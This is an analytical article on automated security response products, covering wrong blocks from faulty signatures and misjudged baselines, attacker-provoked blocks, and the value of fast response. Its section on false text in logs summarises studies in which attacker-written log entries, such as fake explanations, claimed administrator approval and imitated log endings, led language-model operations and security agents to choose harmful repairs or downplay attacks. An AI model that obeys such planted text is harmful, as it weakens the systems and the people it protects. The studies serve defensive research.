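An intruder can also stay within a device's normal pattern. *Antigena Endpoint* describes an intruder who steals documents by uploading them to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, from the computer of an employee who uses it regularly. Darktrace says its product would detect that the employee had never uploaded so much data, by these methods, at that time of day, and would stop the upload without interrupting the employee's legitimate use of OneDrive.

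The intruder in this invented scenario is careless. One who uploaded a few files at a time during office hours would avoid two of the three warning signs. That would slow the theft, so the product might still limit the damage, but the intruder may only want a few files.

Administrators' computers are even harder to protect this way. Heinemeyer says that flagging every use of remote administration tools would produce thousands of false positives, so Darktrace's product flags their use only when it is abnormal for the device. PsExec was unusual on the computer in his case, but if an administrator uses it on dozens of machines every week, it could be part of the pattern of life for the administrator's computer. The product might then allow an intruder to use PsExec from that computer even while enforcing the pattern.

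If an intruder is already present when Darktrace is installed, the product may also learn the intruder's activity as normal, such as the accounts computer contacting the intruder's server every hour. Somayaji and Forrest acknowledged the same risk in pH, which updated its record of each program as the program ran. To reduce the risk, pH discarded what it had recently learned about a program if more than 12 of the program's last 128 calls were anomalous. But it also began to accept unusual behaviour once a program had accumulated enough anomalies over a longer period. Somayaji and Forrest recommended setting that limit below 10 at first, to reduce false positives, and raising it to at least 20 later, so that pH wouldn't learn an attacker's behaviour.

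Darktrace compares each device with its peers, which should expose one infected computer among 20 similar ones. The comparison helps less if the intruder controls most of the group. Enforcing the group's pattern could make matters worse, because Darktrace defines this as allowing the connections and transfers that the device "or any of its peer group typically make". If the product treats one computer's hourly contact with the intruder's server as typical, it may let the other 19 connect to that server too.

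### Evidence that normal work continues

Darktrace still promised uninterrupted work in a blog post of November 20, 2026, but it supports the promise mostly with its own case studies and customer testimonials. Like the stories in its 2017 release, these don't show how often the product interrupts legitimate work.

Darktrace's product page also has figures from an American municipality, where the product responded autonomously to 58% of incidents and saved 4,316 hours of manual response. The page doesn't give the hours employees lost to wrong blocks, which would have to be subtracted from the saving.

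The throttle's developers used a better method, although they published few details. They recorded legitimate traffic and simulated what the throttle would have done to it. Darktrace could do the same with a month of traffic from several customers, including one that was moving to a new file server. It could then count how many legitimate connections each action would have blocked in ten minutes, an hour and a day. Repeating the test with recorded attacks would show how much malicious traffic each action lets through.

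## When automatic blocking stops legitimate work

Without a test like that, the evidence on disruption comes from vendors' incident notices, a few detailed post-mortems and customers' complaints. These sources point to three causes. A product can wrongly treat normal activity in one organisation as suspicious. A faulty update can make it block legitimate activity at many customers at once. A product can also detect a real attack but cut off more than necessary.

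### Misjudging one organisation

PeerSpot's *Darktrace* (2026), a collection of customer reviews, includes a real case similar to that of the accounts computer. Pasan Jayarathna, a network security engineer at Cyberwell Solution, received an alert when a developer copied a file from the company's network to a cloud network. The developer had never done this before because he had only just started building a cloud application. Jayarathna's team asked him about it and found that the copying was legitimate. Darktrace had only raised an alert, so the only consequence of the mistake was that conversation.

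In autonomous mode it could have been more disruptive. Christopher Mangava, who runs cybersecurity at the mining company Tharisa, says in the same collection that Darktrace intervenes there if, for example, more than 2.5 gigabytes of data moves within a few minutes. It blocks for an hour at a time, extends the block if the activity continues, and eventually isolates the device completely. A legitimate backup program that kept retrying could look like continuing data theft, so Darktrace might isolate the computer running it.

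No named Darktrace customer appears to have publicly described an outage of this kind. The nearest account is an anonymous review in G2's *Darktrace / NETWORK Reviews*. In August 2025, a reviewer at a manufacturing company gave the product five stars for cutting devices off as soon as something goes wrong, but added that "very rarely" there are false positives and the IT department has to bring people back online. The reviewer didn't say how many people were affected or how long they waited.

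Another G2 reviewer, a lead support engineer named Robert B., says the automatic blocking is usually right, but that Darktrace sometimes misclassifies devices when their addresses change and attributes one device's activity to another. He doesn't mention a wrong block as a result, but one could easily follow if a printer took over a laptop's old address and Darktrace, still treating it as the laptop, compared the printer's activity with the laptop's pattern of life.

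Customers also disagree about how long Darktrace needs to learn a network. In the PeerSpot collection, one consultant says its alerts are accurate after one or two weeks, while the head of technology operations at Pobl Group says it takes three to six months to become fully effective. Two weeks of traffic may not include a month-end, when an accounts department does work it does at no other time. A customer who turned on autonomous mode after two weeks could therefore have legitimate work blocked during the first payroll run.

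Vectra reports two more serious outages, both involving forged resets. It doesn't name the organisations or the products, it learned of both outages second-hand, and it competes with vendors whose products use resets. In one account, resets corrupted an organisation's self-service application for buying services, so for several days customers had to buy through human operators. Vectra doesn't say whether the product had mistaken legitimate traffic for an attack or was responding to a real one.

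In the other story, a product classed BGP connections inside a data centre as malicious and reset them, which brought the data centre down. Routers use BGP to tell each other which networks they can reach. Two routers exchange this information over a single TCP connection that may stay open for months. If the connection closes, each router normally discards the routes it learned from the other, and traffic that depended on those routes fails unless it can take another path.

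The BGP story is technically plausible, because a BGP connection carries little data while the routes are stable, which makes it easy to reset. The story also shows how much the harm from a wrong block can vary between connections. The earlier example put the harm from wrongly blocking one upload at 50, which would be far too low for a connection that keeps a data centre running.

### Faulty signatures

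Vendors of intrusion prevention products regularly send new signatures to their customers' firewalls. If a signature is too broad, the firewalls block legitimate traffic on every network with matching traffic.

Palo Alto Networks' *Content 9104 Pulled Out* (2026) explains one such error. The firewall company had written a signature to detect an attack on D-Link routers. The attacker hides a command in the name that a device gives when it asks for a network address through DHCP. The signature searched the name for a command but didn't check where the matching text began or ended. Palo Alto Networks doesn't give the text it searched for, but a search for "ping", for example, would have matched a laptop called "shipping-3".

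On May 21, 2026, Palo Alto Networks customers reported that their firewalls were blocking legitimate traffic. A device can't obtain or renew its IP address if its DHCP request is blocked. The company says an error in a signature disrupted traffic for "multiple customers", and it corrected the signature in its next update, content 9105.

An earlier update, content 8880, caused similar trouble around August 2024. It added a signature for a critical flaw in the Windows service that manages remote desktop licences. In *Alert ID 95501 Microsoft Windows Remote Desktop Licensing Service*, a thread on Palo Alto Networks' forum, a customer reported that their firewall was blocking much of the traffic between their servers and licence servers, and several others reported the same problem. The vendor withdrew the update and disabled the signature in content 8881.

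While they waited, customers restored their traffic in different ways:

- One went back to the previous update and turned off further threat updates, which also kept out any good new signatures.
- Another turned off vulnerability protection for the affected firewall rule.
- Others made an exception for the one signature, so that the firewall would raise an alert for it instead of blocking.

The exception was the safest of the three. The other two left gaps in the customer's protection that could outlast the false positive if nobody remembered to turn the protection back on.

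In the thread *IPS Signature Update today caused DNS/Server issues*, WatchGuard customers describe a wrong block that was harder to recognise. Immediately after a signature update at about noon, one customer's laptops could no longer print or connect to servers. Another customer's Windows file sharing failed while basic connectivity tests and name lookups still worked, so a quick check would have suggested a healthy network. A reply confirmed the false positive and advised customers to return to the previous signature set.

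Some signatures cause firewalls to reset legitimate connections. In *ThreatID 81845* (2022), a Palo Alto Networks customer reports that the firewall was resetting users' connections to a local web server. The signature responsible was supposed to detect web shells, pages that an intruder plants on a web server to run commands on it. The vendor released a corrected version on May 3, 2022.

Boston University's *System Admins reporting service access issues* (2022) is a rare notice in which a named organisation gives exact times. On December 21, 2022, the university's system administrators had trouble reaching some servers from 11:00 a.m. until 3:45 p.m., though ordinary users seemed unaffected. Staff published three updates before identifying the cause, a new anti-spyware signature file on the university's Palo Alto Networks firewall. The firewall was most likely blocking traffic, though the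 university didn't specify this.

A product can also block legitimate traffic because of a fault in its own software. F5's *Bug ID 2228789* (2026) describes an intrusion prevention feature that drops DNS responses sent over TCP if they are longer than 6,948 bytes. Legitimate responses can exceed this when they list many servers and carry the keys for DNSSEC, a system that protects DNS answers against forgery. F5 opened the bug on February 24, 2026, and listed no fix as of July 28. Its workaround is to change the feature's action so that it no longer drops these responses.

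### Faulty reputation data and false alerts

Some products block internet addresses based on reputation data, some of which comes from outside lists. Palo Alto Networks' *ADNS/ADNSR* (2026) reports that on March 6, 2026, one of the company's detectors misclassified a harmless domain used to deliver web content. Several outside intelligence feeds had classed the domain as malicious. Their agreement may have been weak evidence, since feeds that copy from one another can repeat the same error. The vendor disabled the signature and promised a safeguard for CNAME records, which make one domain name an alias for another.

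The same vendor had two similar problems that winter. According to IsDown's *Outage in Palo Alto Networks* (2025), a copy of the vendor's notice, a faulty detector began blocking harmless web addresses on December 16, 2025, and the vendor disabled the detector's signatures that day. According to another notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *AURL/ADNS* (2026), the vendor's filters briefly miscategorized a Microsoft Teams domain on the morning of February 12, which "may have caused interruptions" to Teams.

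Microsoft's account lockouts of April 2025 began after the company found on April 18 that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens, instead of only information about them. These tokens let a program stay signed in without asking for the password again. Anyone who obtained the logs might have been able to use the tokens, so Microsoft cancelled them. This should only have made people sign in again, but it also generated alerts that their credentials might have leaked, and Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, blocked accounts because of the supposed risk.

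Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reconstructs one lockout from the logs. At 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday, April 19, a Microsoft process installed an application called MACE Credential Revocation in the customer's system. At 05:01 the application cancelled the account owner's tokens. The owner then found the account on a list of risky users because of "leaked credentials". Resetting the password unblocked it.

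Only one account at that customer was affected, but other customers reported several. SOCRadar (2025) describes a sudden influx of alerts at many organisations, with widespread lockouts, while Microsoft spoke only of "a small percentage of users". TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft gave different users different explanations, and Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that Microsoft blamed the new application. Microsoft's statement about the tokens dates the alerts to April 20, a day later than the customer's log does.

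Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025 wrongly blocked some visitors to affected websites, though most saw an error page instead. Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites, and its Bot Management product scores every request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. Customers can block requests with a suspicious score. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the scoring model reads a file of traits to consider, and a database query rebuilds that file every five minutes. After engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, the query began returning duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200.

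The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software failed when it read the oversized file. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as the mark of a bot. On that version, customers who blocked bots turned away ordinary visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. The zero stood for a missing score, and rules that ignored missing scores would have let the visitors through, along with any bots.

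Cloudflare restored a good file at 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began, but didn't say how many customers had blocked visitors by mistake. It promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and to add more switches to turn off a feature everywhere at once. Such errors can be much shorter if the vendor notices quickly. DataDome's *False positive rate*, a notice from another bot detection company, reports that a model deployment problem may have raised false positives for some customers, but for only two minutes.

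Endpoint products have made similar mistakes with files. On April 21, 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to identify svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, as a virus. Affected computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections, so many couldn't download the corrected update and staff had to repair them by hand. On January 13, 2023, an update to Microsoft Defender made one of its rules delete program shortcuts from Windows computers. The programs still worked, and Microsoft corrected the rule and published a script to recreate some of the shortcuts. A blocked connection usually works again once the block ends, but somebody has to restore a deleted file.

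### Why a faulty update reaches furthest

When Darktrace mistakes a company's backup for a threat, the error usually affects only that company, because the product learns each customer's normal activity separately. A faulty signature, by contrast, affects every customer whose traffic matches it.

Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers and can either release a signature to all of them at once or try it on 100 randomly chosen customers first. The table assumes that every affected customer in the trial would notice the problem and report it:

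| Share of customers with matching legitimate traffic | Customers affected by a full release | Chance that the trial reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 18% |

A trial would therefore prevent the largest disruptions but miss many of the smaller ones. A trial too short to include a weekly or monthly task would also be less useful than the table suggests.

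Trials also take time, and meanwhile the other 9,900 customers have no protection against an attack that may already be under way. Cloudflare says it sends new files across its network so quickly because the people who run bots soon change their tactics. Fast distribution also helps with repairs, since the vendor can correct a signature once and send the correction to everyone, but a company whose unusual work sets off false positives may have to make its own adjustments to the product.

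Public cases probably exaggerate how common faulty updates are compared with local misjudgements. When many customers lose traffic on the same morning, they find each other on forums, and the vendor comes under pressure to explain. A company that loses the use of one laptop for an hour has no other affected customers to discuss it with. A single faulty update can disrupt more organisations than a single local mistake, but local mistakes could still cause more lost work in total.

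### A real attack and a broad response

In the clearest public example of a correct detection followed by wide disruption, people rather than software carried out the response. John Sotillo, director of information services at the University of Kent, says the university's security systems detected a breach in one part of its network. Staff isolated the School of Engineering's domain, the group of accounts and computers that share its login servers, and reset about 1,000 users' passwords.

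When staff isolated that one domain, they also disrupted logins for the university's Wi-Fi and wired network connections, presumably because those logins depended on it. Sotillo warned that some staff would take time to recover from the incident. He calls the measures necessary, and he may well be right, since the attack could have spread. In the fuller version of the cost rule, the lost network access belongs in R, the cost of a response, which applies even when the attack is real.

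An automated product could cause the same kind of outage much faster, for example by isolating a server that hosts dozens of virtual machines because one of them is infected. There are few public reports of this, perhaps because an organisation that has just stopped an intruder blames the whole outage on the attack. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the downtime was caused by the response.

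### Correct blocks that looked like false alarms

People can also mistake a correct block for a false positive. In March 2023, security software began blocking the desktop application of 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses. The application came from 3CX and carried its valid digital signature, so some customers on the company's forum assumed that the security software was wrong. About a week later, security companies reported that intruders had put malicious code into 3CX's releases. Any customer who had made an exception for the application had allowed that code to run.

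To the people affected, this would have looked much like the trouble with content 8880. In both cases security products suddenly blocked a familiar program, and other customers reported the same thing. Finding others on a forum with the same problem shows only that it has a shared cause, which could be a bad signature from the security vendor or a compromised release from the software vendor.

The customer's licence servers already had Microsoft's patch, but this did not show that the alarm was false. An attacker can send a malicious request to a patched server, and a firewall would be right to block it even though the attack would fail. To find out whether the alarm was real, someone has to examine the traffic or the program that triggered the detection. An exception added before then restores the customer's work but also lets through whatever the product was blocking, which helps the attacker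 if the alarm was real.

The 3CX case also shows why customers' complaints are an unreliable measure of false positives. Anyone counting complaints in that first week would have counted correct blocks as errors.

### Why public cases cannot give a rate

Many wrong blocks probably go unrecognised. ADN Solutions, which manages other companies' IT, received several reports at once that the internet was down. It could still reach its clients' networks and its monitoring showed no faults, but very little traffic was getting through. It eventually found in the logs that the clients' Fortinet firewalls were blocking most traffic because of one signature, and an update fixed the problem. A person whose connection fails once because of a forged reset is even less likely to find the cause, and will probably try again.

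When customers suspect a wrong block, the vendor may not confirm it. Team-IT (2024), a user on Fortinet's forum, reported that a firewall had blocked nearly all traffic from 7 p.m. on July 3 until 5 a.m. the next day. Fortinet's staff asked for details but didn't confirm a faulty signature. Epitaph91 (July 2026) asked in *Domain was blocked by dns botnet C&C* about valid websites that a Fortinet product was blocking as part of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Another user reported the same behaviour, but that shows only that the blocks had a shared cause, as with 3CX.

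In *Fortinet-all_rules SQL-Injection-02 false positive caused an outage!*, terren reports that a Fortinet rule running on Amazon's web firewall blocked legitimate traffic to a critical part of the user's system. The user had changed nothing, and Amazon eventually said that other customers had the same problem.

Confirmed cases often lack the details needed to measure them. Netskope's *CTEP/IPS Threat Content Update Release Notes 99.0.1.277* (2022) lists the numbers of 20 signatures that the company removed because of false positives, but not whether each one had blocked a customer's traffic or had only failed an internal test. The Entra lockouts never appeared on Microsoft's service health dashboard, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. The notice about Teams went up on February 14, more than a day after the problem had ended.

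Even the length of a well-documented incident can be uncertain. For the DHCP signature of May 2026, IsDown's *Content 9104 Pulled Out* (2026) lists the incident as starting on May 20 and lasting three days. But Palo Alto Networks dates customers' reports to May 21, and Pingoru's *Palo Alto Networks incident* (2026) lists the incident as resolved early on May 23, which suggests about two days at most. Both sites track the vendor's notices rather than the disruption at each customer, which lasted until the customer made an exception or installed the fix. That could take minutes or continue into the following week.

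Customer reviews have a different bias: people who have abandoned a product are less likely to review its current version, so reviews tend to come from customers it suits. Senseon's Brad Freeman, who used to manage a security operations team, recalls that companies quickly turned off early intrusion prevention systems because of the disruption. G2 lists 46 reviews of Darktrace's network product and counts false positives as a complaint in two of them. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the reviews don't record how many actions the product took or which mode it was in.

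Calculating the rate of wrong actions requires the number of wrong actions and the total number of actions, and neither is public. Suppose ten wrong blocks by a product are publicly known. If one in ten wrong blocks becomes public, there were 100 altogether, but if only one in 1,000 does, there were 10,000. If the product took between 100,000 and a million actions, then between 0.01% and 10% of them were wrong. Microsoft claims 99% precision for its own product, which implies an error rate of 1%, so this range runs from a hundredth of that rate to ten times it.

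## How attackers can provoke harmful blocks

Anyone who can imitate the activity that triggers a block can provoke one. Even a reliable rate of accidental errors wouldn't cover these deliberate ones. A login page that locks an account after five wrong passwords has the same weakness. The lock slows down password guessing, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock out the account's owner.

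A detector's 99% precision on past incidents reflects how often ordinary work happens to resemble an attack. That precision may not hold against an attacker who knows what the detector looks for, because the attacker can deliberately trigger false positives and choose whom they hurt. The attacker can also use them to make the product isolate a company's servers or change its firewall rules, which an outsider can't do directly.

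### Forged traffic from innocent addresses

An attacker can send packets with a false source address, and they will arrive unless a network along the way filters them out. For example, an attacker could send a company hostile-looking packets that carry its bank's address. If the security product blocks that address, the accounts department can't make payments. The attack works even though the attacker never receives a reply.

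The best measurements of this problem come from research on censorship. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, 2025) examines how China's national filtering system blocks QUIC connections. The first packet of a QUIC connection is encrypted, but anyone who observes it can work out the key. Since April 2024, the Great Firewall has decrypted these packets and checked the website name inside. If the name is on its blocklist, it drops all UDP traffic from that computer to the same address and port for 180 seconds. A single packet can start the block, and the system doesn't wait for the server to answer, so a forged packet works as well as a real one.

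The researchers tested this on their own machines. They used a server in Guangzhou and one computer in each of 32 Amazon cloud regions outside China. Each computer sent the server 360 DNS lookups, one every five seconds for half an hour. Meanwhile, one machine in the United States sent forged packets that appeared to come from each of the 32 computers.

| Amazon regions | Share of lookups that reached the server |
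|---|---|
| 17, including London, Paris and Oregon | 3% to 7% |
| 7, including Frankfurt and Tokyo | 31% to 68% |
| 8, including Singapore and Sydney | 100% |

In the 17 worst-affected regions, most of the lookups that got through did so just after a block expired, before the next forged packet restarted it. All eight unaffected computers could trigger the block with their own packets, so the forged packets had probably entered China by a different route from theirs. A company that sends all its traffic through one firewall wouldn't have this accidental protection.

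Zohaib and colleagues reported the problem to the Chinese authorities in January 2025 and received no reply. From March 13, traffic from outside China no longer triggered the block, but an attacker inside the country could still trigger it.

In *Your Censor is My Censor* (2021), Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues used forged packets to make censorship systems block traffic between two computers. According to a summary by Lantern, a maker of anti-censorship software, the systems they tested in China, Iran and Kazakhstan all reacted before the two computers had completed a TCP connection. Lantern notes that in Iran and Kazakhstan, the victim's own automatic retries prolonged the block, because each matching packet the victim sent restarted its timer.

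Both studies tested censorship systems, not commercial NDR products. A product that only resets individual TCP connections should be less exposed, because a forged packet may not belong to any real connection for the product to cut. The risk is greater with actions that stay in effect after the traffic that triggered them has stopped, such as adding an address to a firewall's blocklist.

### Hostile activity from a real account

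An intruder who already controls an account or a computer inside the company can provoke a block without forging anything. If they openly attack other machines from a server that everyone uses, the product may isolate that server. If they openly misuse a security analyst's stolen login, the product may disable the account just when the response team needs it. If the product disables the accounts of the few people who can reverse its actions, there may be nobody left to reverse them.

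The detection is correct in these cases, so they would count as successes in a precision figure. The harm comes from the response, which is R in the fuller version of the cost rule, and the intruder can pick a machine where R is high. An intruder with full control of a server could switch it off directly, so provoking the product is more useful to one with an ordinary account, who may be able to reach a shared server but not shut it down.

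### False text in logs

Some newer tools use a language model to read logs and choose a response. Logs often contain text that outsiders wrote. For example, the record of a failed login may include whatever username somebody typed. A model that reads the log therefore also reads any text an attacker put there.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested an attack on agents that keep IT systems running. Such an agent receives an alert about a fault, searches the logs and other measurements for a cause, then proposes or carries out a repair. The attacker had no login or inside knowledge and could only send requests to a public website. Some of the failed requests left the attacker's text in the system's records. This text gave a plausible but false explanation for the errors and recommended a harmful repair: installing software from an untrusted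 source, returning to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting.

The researchers tested every combination of two agent designs, two OpenAI models, three applications and the three repairs five times, for 180 trials. The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of trials, or 89% based on the 20 failed runs the paper lists. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, so later models may be more resistant. A trial counted as a success if the agent's solution matched the attacker's, whether or not anyone carried it out. Another language model judged the matches, and the researchers checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

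Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanations with direct orders to the agent, using ten standard phrases for overriding a model's instructions. None worked, even in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of these runs. The false explanations probably did better because they appeared to help the agent with its existing task.

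The paper also proposes a defence, AIOpsShield. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends test requests containing a unique marker and searches the logs for it to find which fields outsiders can fill. It then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12", before the agent reads them. None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place. It could still miss outsiders' text in a field that the tests didn't reach, or in a log with no regular structure. It also can't stop an attacker who reaches the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool.

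This defence would be more of a handicap in security work than in diagnosing ordinary faults, because outsiders' text seldom helps to explain a fault but is often the main evidence of an attack. If a neutral label replaced the text of a web request, for example, the model would not see a database command hidden in it. A company could have a conventional detector examine the original text and pass only its verdict to the model, but the model would then miss any attack the detector missed.

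Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI agents in security operations, though they tested it only on IT operations agents. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested a model on security logs. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 200 artificial log records in each of 48 combinations of attack, defence and task. In each set, 120 records described malicious activity and contained text meant to mislead the model.

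On average, the misleading text succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest one. Some methods worked much better. A claim that a security administrator had approved the activity led the undefended model to label 68% of the attacks harmless. When the text imitated the end of the log followed by a harmless verdict, 96% of the model's summaries omitted or downplayed the attack. The strongest defence reduced this to 38%.

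These tests measured how well an attacker could hide an attack, not provoke a block, and the model couldn't take any actions. Text that makes a harmless computer look malicious might work as well or better, since it wouldn't have to outweigh real evidence of an attack. But the 26.6% figure can't be used to estimate how often it would succeed.

Other designs from 2026 limit what a misled model can do. In *PocketAgents* (2026), a separate program checks each report from the model before acting on it. The action has to be a permitted type, and its target has to appear in the data the agent retrieved. This should prevent the agent from isolating a machine it has invented, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a machine that an attacker had framed, because the false evidence would put that machine in the data. The evaluation did not test misleading text or measure the false positive rate. *Agentic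 Cloud Decoys* (2026) assumes that attackers write part of the log, and lists an earlier system for autonomous network response that did not make this assumption.

### Provoked deletions by endpoint products

The closest evidence on commercial products is about file deletion. A legitimate file can look malicious if it contains a byte sequence from a malware signature. SafeBreach, a security company, sent a Windows web server a request containing such a sequence. The server recorded the request in its log, and Microsoft Defender deleted the log.

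In slides for Black Hat Asia 2024, the researchers report that they also deleted four different databases remotely. Microsoft released a fix, but the researchers considered it incomplete. Techzine reports that attackers first need access to the files or databases, but in the web server example an attacker only had to send a request that the server would log. In an earlier SafeBreach test, described in Dark Reading's *For Cyberattackers, Popular EDR Tools Can Turn into Destructive Data Wipers*, 6 of 11 endpoint products had a flaw that could let an attacker use them to erase data.

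All of these were demonstrations by researchers. None of the accounts describes a confirmed attack in which someone provoked a harmful block by a commercial response product. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because the researchers were looking for flaws, not collecting incidents. A victim might also mistake a provoked block for an ordinary false positive and record it as one.

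### Countermeasures and their costs

The studies of forged traffic discuss some ways to prevent provoked blocks but don't measure how well these methods would work in a commercial product. The case for the measures below is therefore based mostly on reasoning.

A product can guard against forged source addresses by requiring a completed handshake before it blocks an address. When a TCP connection opens, each end has to acknowledge a number the other has just sent. A forger elsewhere on the internet doesn't receive the number, because it goes to the real owner of the address. However, a product that waits for the handshake can't block on the first packet, and it may ignore scans that never complete a connection. It also has to observe both directions of the traffic and keep track of unfinished connections.

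UDP has no handshake of its own. The Great Firewall could wait for the server's QUIC reply before blocking, but Zohaib and colleagues point out that the reply may take a route the firewall doesn't monitor, and that an attacker could forge both sides of the exchange.

A never-block list names machines and accounts that the product must not block, such as DNS servers, important suppliers and the response team's own accounts. These are the targets an attacker would most like the product to cut off. But if an intruder takes over one of them, the product can't block it. A less risky version would require human confirmation before blocking anything on the list, or allow only narrow blocks, as Microsoft does on domain controllers.

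A limit on actions per hour caps the damage an attacker can cause by provoking blocks. If a product can isolate at most ten laptops an hour, and each wrong isolation costs 2,000, the attacker can cause at most 20,000 of damage an hour. Isolating the core server just once would cost 400,000, though, so the limit should take account of the cost of each action as well as the number of actions. An attacker could also provoke ten isolations to use up the limit, then start the real attack. The product could then require human confirmation for further actions, but the attack would continue until somebody responded.

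Expiry times limit the harm from a single forged trigger but do little against repeated ones. With a 180-second block, an attacker needs 480 successful triggers a day to keep two computers from communicating. Shortening the block to one minute raises this to 1,440, which is still easy for a program. A shorter block also lets a real intruder reconnect sooner. The product shouldn't restart the timer just because the blocked computer keeps retrying. After several blocks in a row, it could prompt a person to check whether the evidence is genuine.

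Requiring evidence from more than one source makes forgery harder. Before isolating the accounts computer for attacking its neighbours, the product could check whether the agent on that computer recorded it sending the packets. This check takes time and requires an agent on the computer, and the product will miss attacks that only one source detects.

An attacker may also be able to plant false evidence in several sources at once. One forged packet can appear in the records of a firewall, a network sensor and a server, but those three records are evidence of only one event. Even independent sources don't prevent a harmful block when an intruder misuses a real account to get a server isolated, because they all correctly indicate an attack.

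## Whether acting without a person limits the damage

Companies that use automated blocking accept some wrong blocks, and the risk that an attacker will trigger more, because they expect waiting for a person to do more harm. They are right only if the intruder would otherwise do serious damage before anyone answered the alert, and if the block holds until someone permanently removes the intruder.

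### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint security, tracks "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move to another machine after first gaining access. It reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, the intruder began extracting data within four minutes of first gaining access.

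*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an even shorter median time of 22 seconds between a break-in and the handover of access to a second criminal group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The figure comes from the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The time fell so far because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may still wait before using them, so the figure doesn't measure how soon the damage begins. Handovers happened in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

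Data theft usually takes longer. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) reports a time of 72 minutes from first access to theft "in the fastest attacks". KBI Media's version of the announcement, *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), defines these as the fastest quarter of intrusions, which took 285 minutes a year earlier. The company drew on more than 750 cases from October 2024 to September 2025.

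Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The typical intruder in these cases took hours to try to get into Active Directory and days to steal data.

| Event | Time since the intruder got in | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a second machine | 29 minutes (average) | CrowdStrike |
| Data theft, fastest quarter of cases | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
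| First attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours (median) | Sophos |
| Data theft, all types of attack | 79 hours | Sophos |
| Detection | 3 days (median) | Sophos |
| Detection | 14 days (median) | Kutscher |

In the Sophos rows, the typical theft seems to come after the typical detection, presumably because many intruders steal nothing, so the two figures describe different sets of cases.

All four companies sell security products or services, and reporting short attack times helps them sell. In *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, an article for the training organisation SANS, Chapman (2026) also warns that each company's statistics reflect its own clients and may not match another organisation's experience. For example, a bank with Mandiant on call probably attracts different intruders from a builder with 100 employees.

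CrowdStrike attributes the faster breakouts to AI. Other investigators found less evidence of this in 2025. Kutscher doesn't consider it a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a fake video that the victim reported before it did any harm. But the Sophos cases end in October 2025, so they don't cover the AI agents that attackers have used since.

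The figures published later in 2026 concern narrower events. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign in which intruders used stolen access to an AI service to make nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Nobody could have approved a response in time to prevent most of those requests, although an ordinary limit on requests per account might have done so. In its announcement of the same August report, CrowdStrike says that groups linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of demonstration code being published. That speed gives companies less time to install patches, but the 24-hour figure doesn't measure how fast intruders move once inside a network.

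### What a faster response gains

The average breakout time allows a rough estimate of what speed is worth. Suppose an intruder who hasn't yet moved to a second machine is equally likely to do so in any given minute, with an average wait of 29 minutes. The chance that the intruder has spread before a response t minutes after the first access is then:

**1 − e^(−t/29)**

| Response after first access | Chance that the intruder has already spread |
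|---|---|
| 128 seconds | 7% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 87% |
| 8 hours | Almost 100% |

Real breakout times surely vary less neatly than the table suggests, but it supports the basic argument for automation. An analyst who takes 20 minutes to read an alert, check it and isolate a laptop is working quickly, and may still be too late half the time. CyberExperts' *128 seconds to disruption* (2026), an article on the QNET attack, also compares a two-minute response with a 20-minute one, but warns that a vendor's case study shows a best case.

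The table also makes automated response look better than it is, because it counts time from the first access, while the 128 seconds at QNET started when Defender flagged suspicious activity. A product can't respond to an intruder it hasn't detected, and detection takes up most of the time in the investigators' figures. In the cases that Sophos handled, data theft typically came 1.87 hours before detection. If a product had isolated the machine two minutes after detection, the data would typically have been stolen nearly two hours earlier. Isolation might still have prevented encryption, which often comes last.

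Automated response therefore helps most when the product detects an attack early and people would have been slow to react, such as at night or on weekends. Sophos found that 88.1% of ransomware launches and 78.85% of data thefts happened outside working hours. It treats working hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, in the victim's time zone.

Attackers avoid working hours less deliberately than these percentages suggest. Only 50 of the 168 hours in a week are working hours by this definition, so an intruder who ignored the clock would strike outside them 70% of the time. Ransomware attackers do prefer to strike outside working hours. Only 11.9% of ransomware arrived during those hours, compared with the 29.8% expected by chance. In a separate set of 321 attacks of all kinds since 2023, 37.1% started between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., more than twice the share expected by chance.

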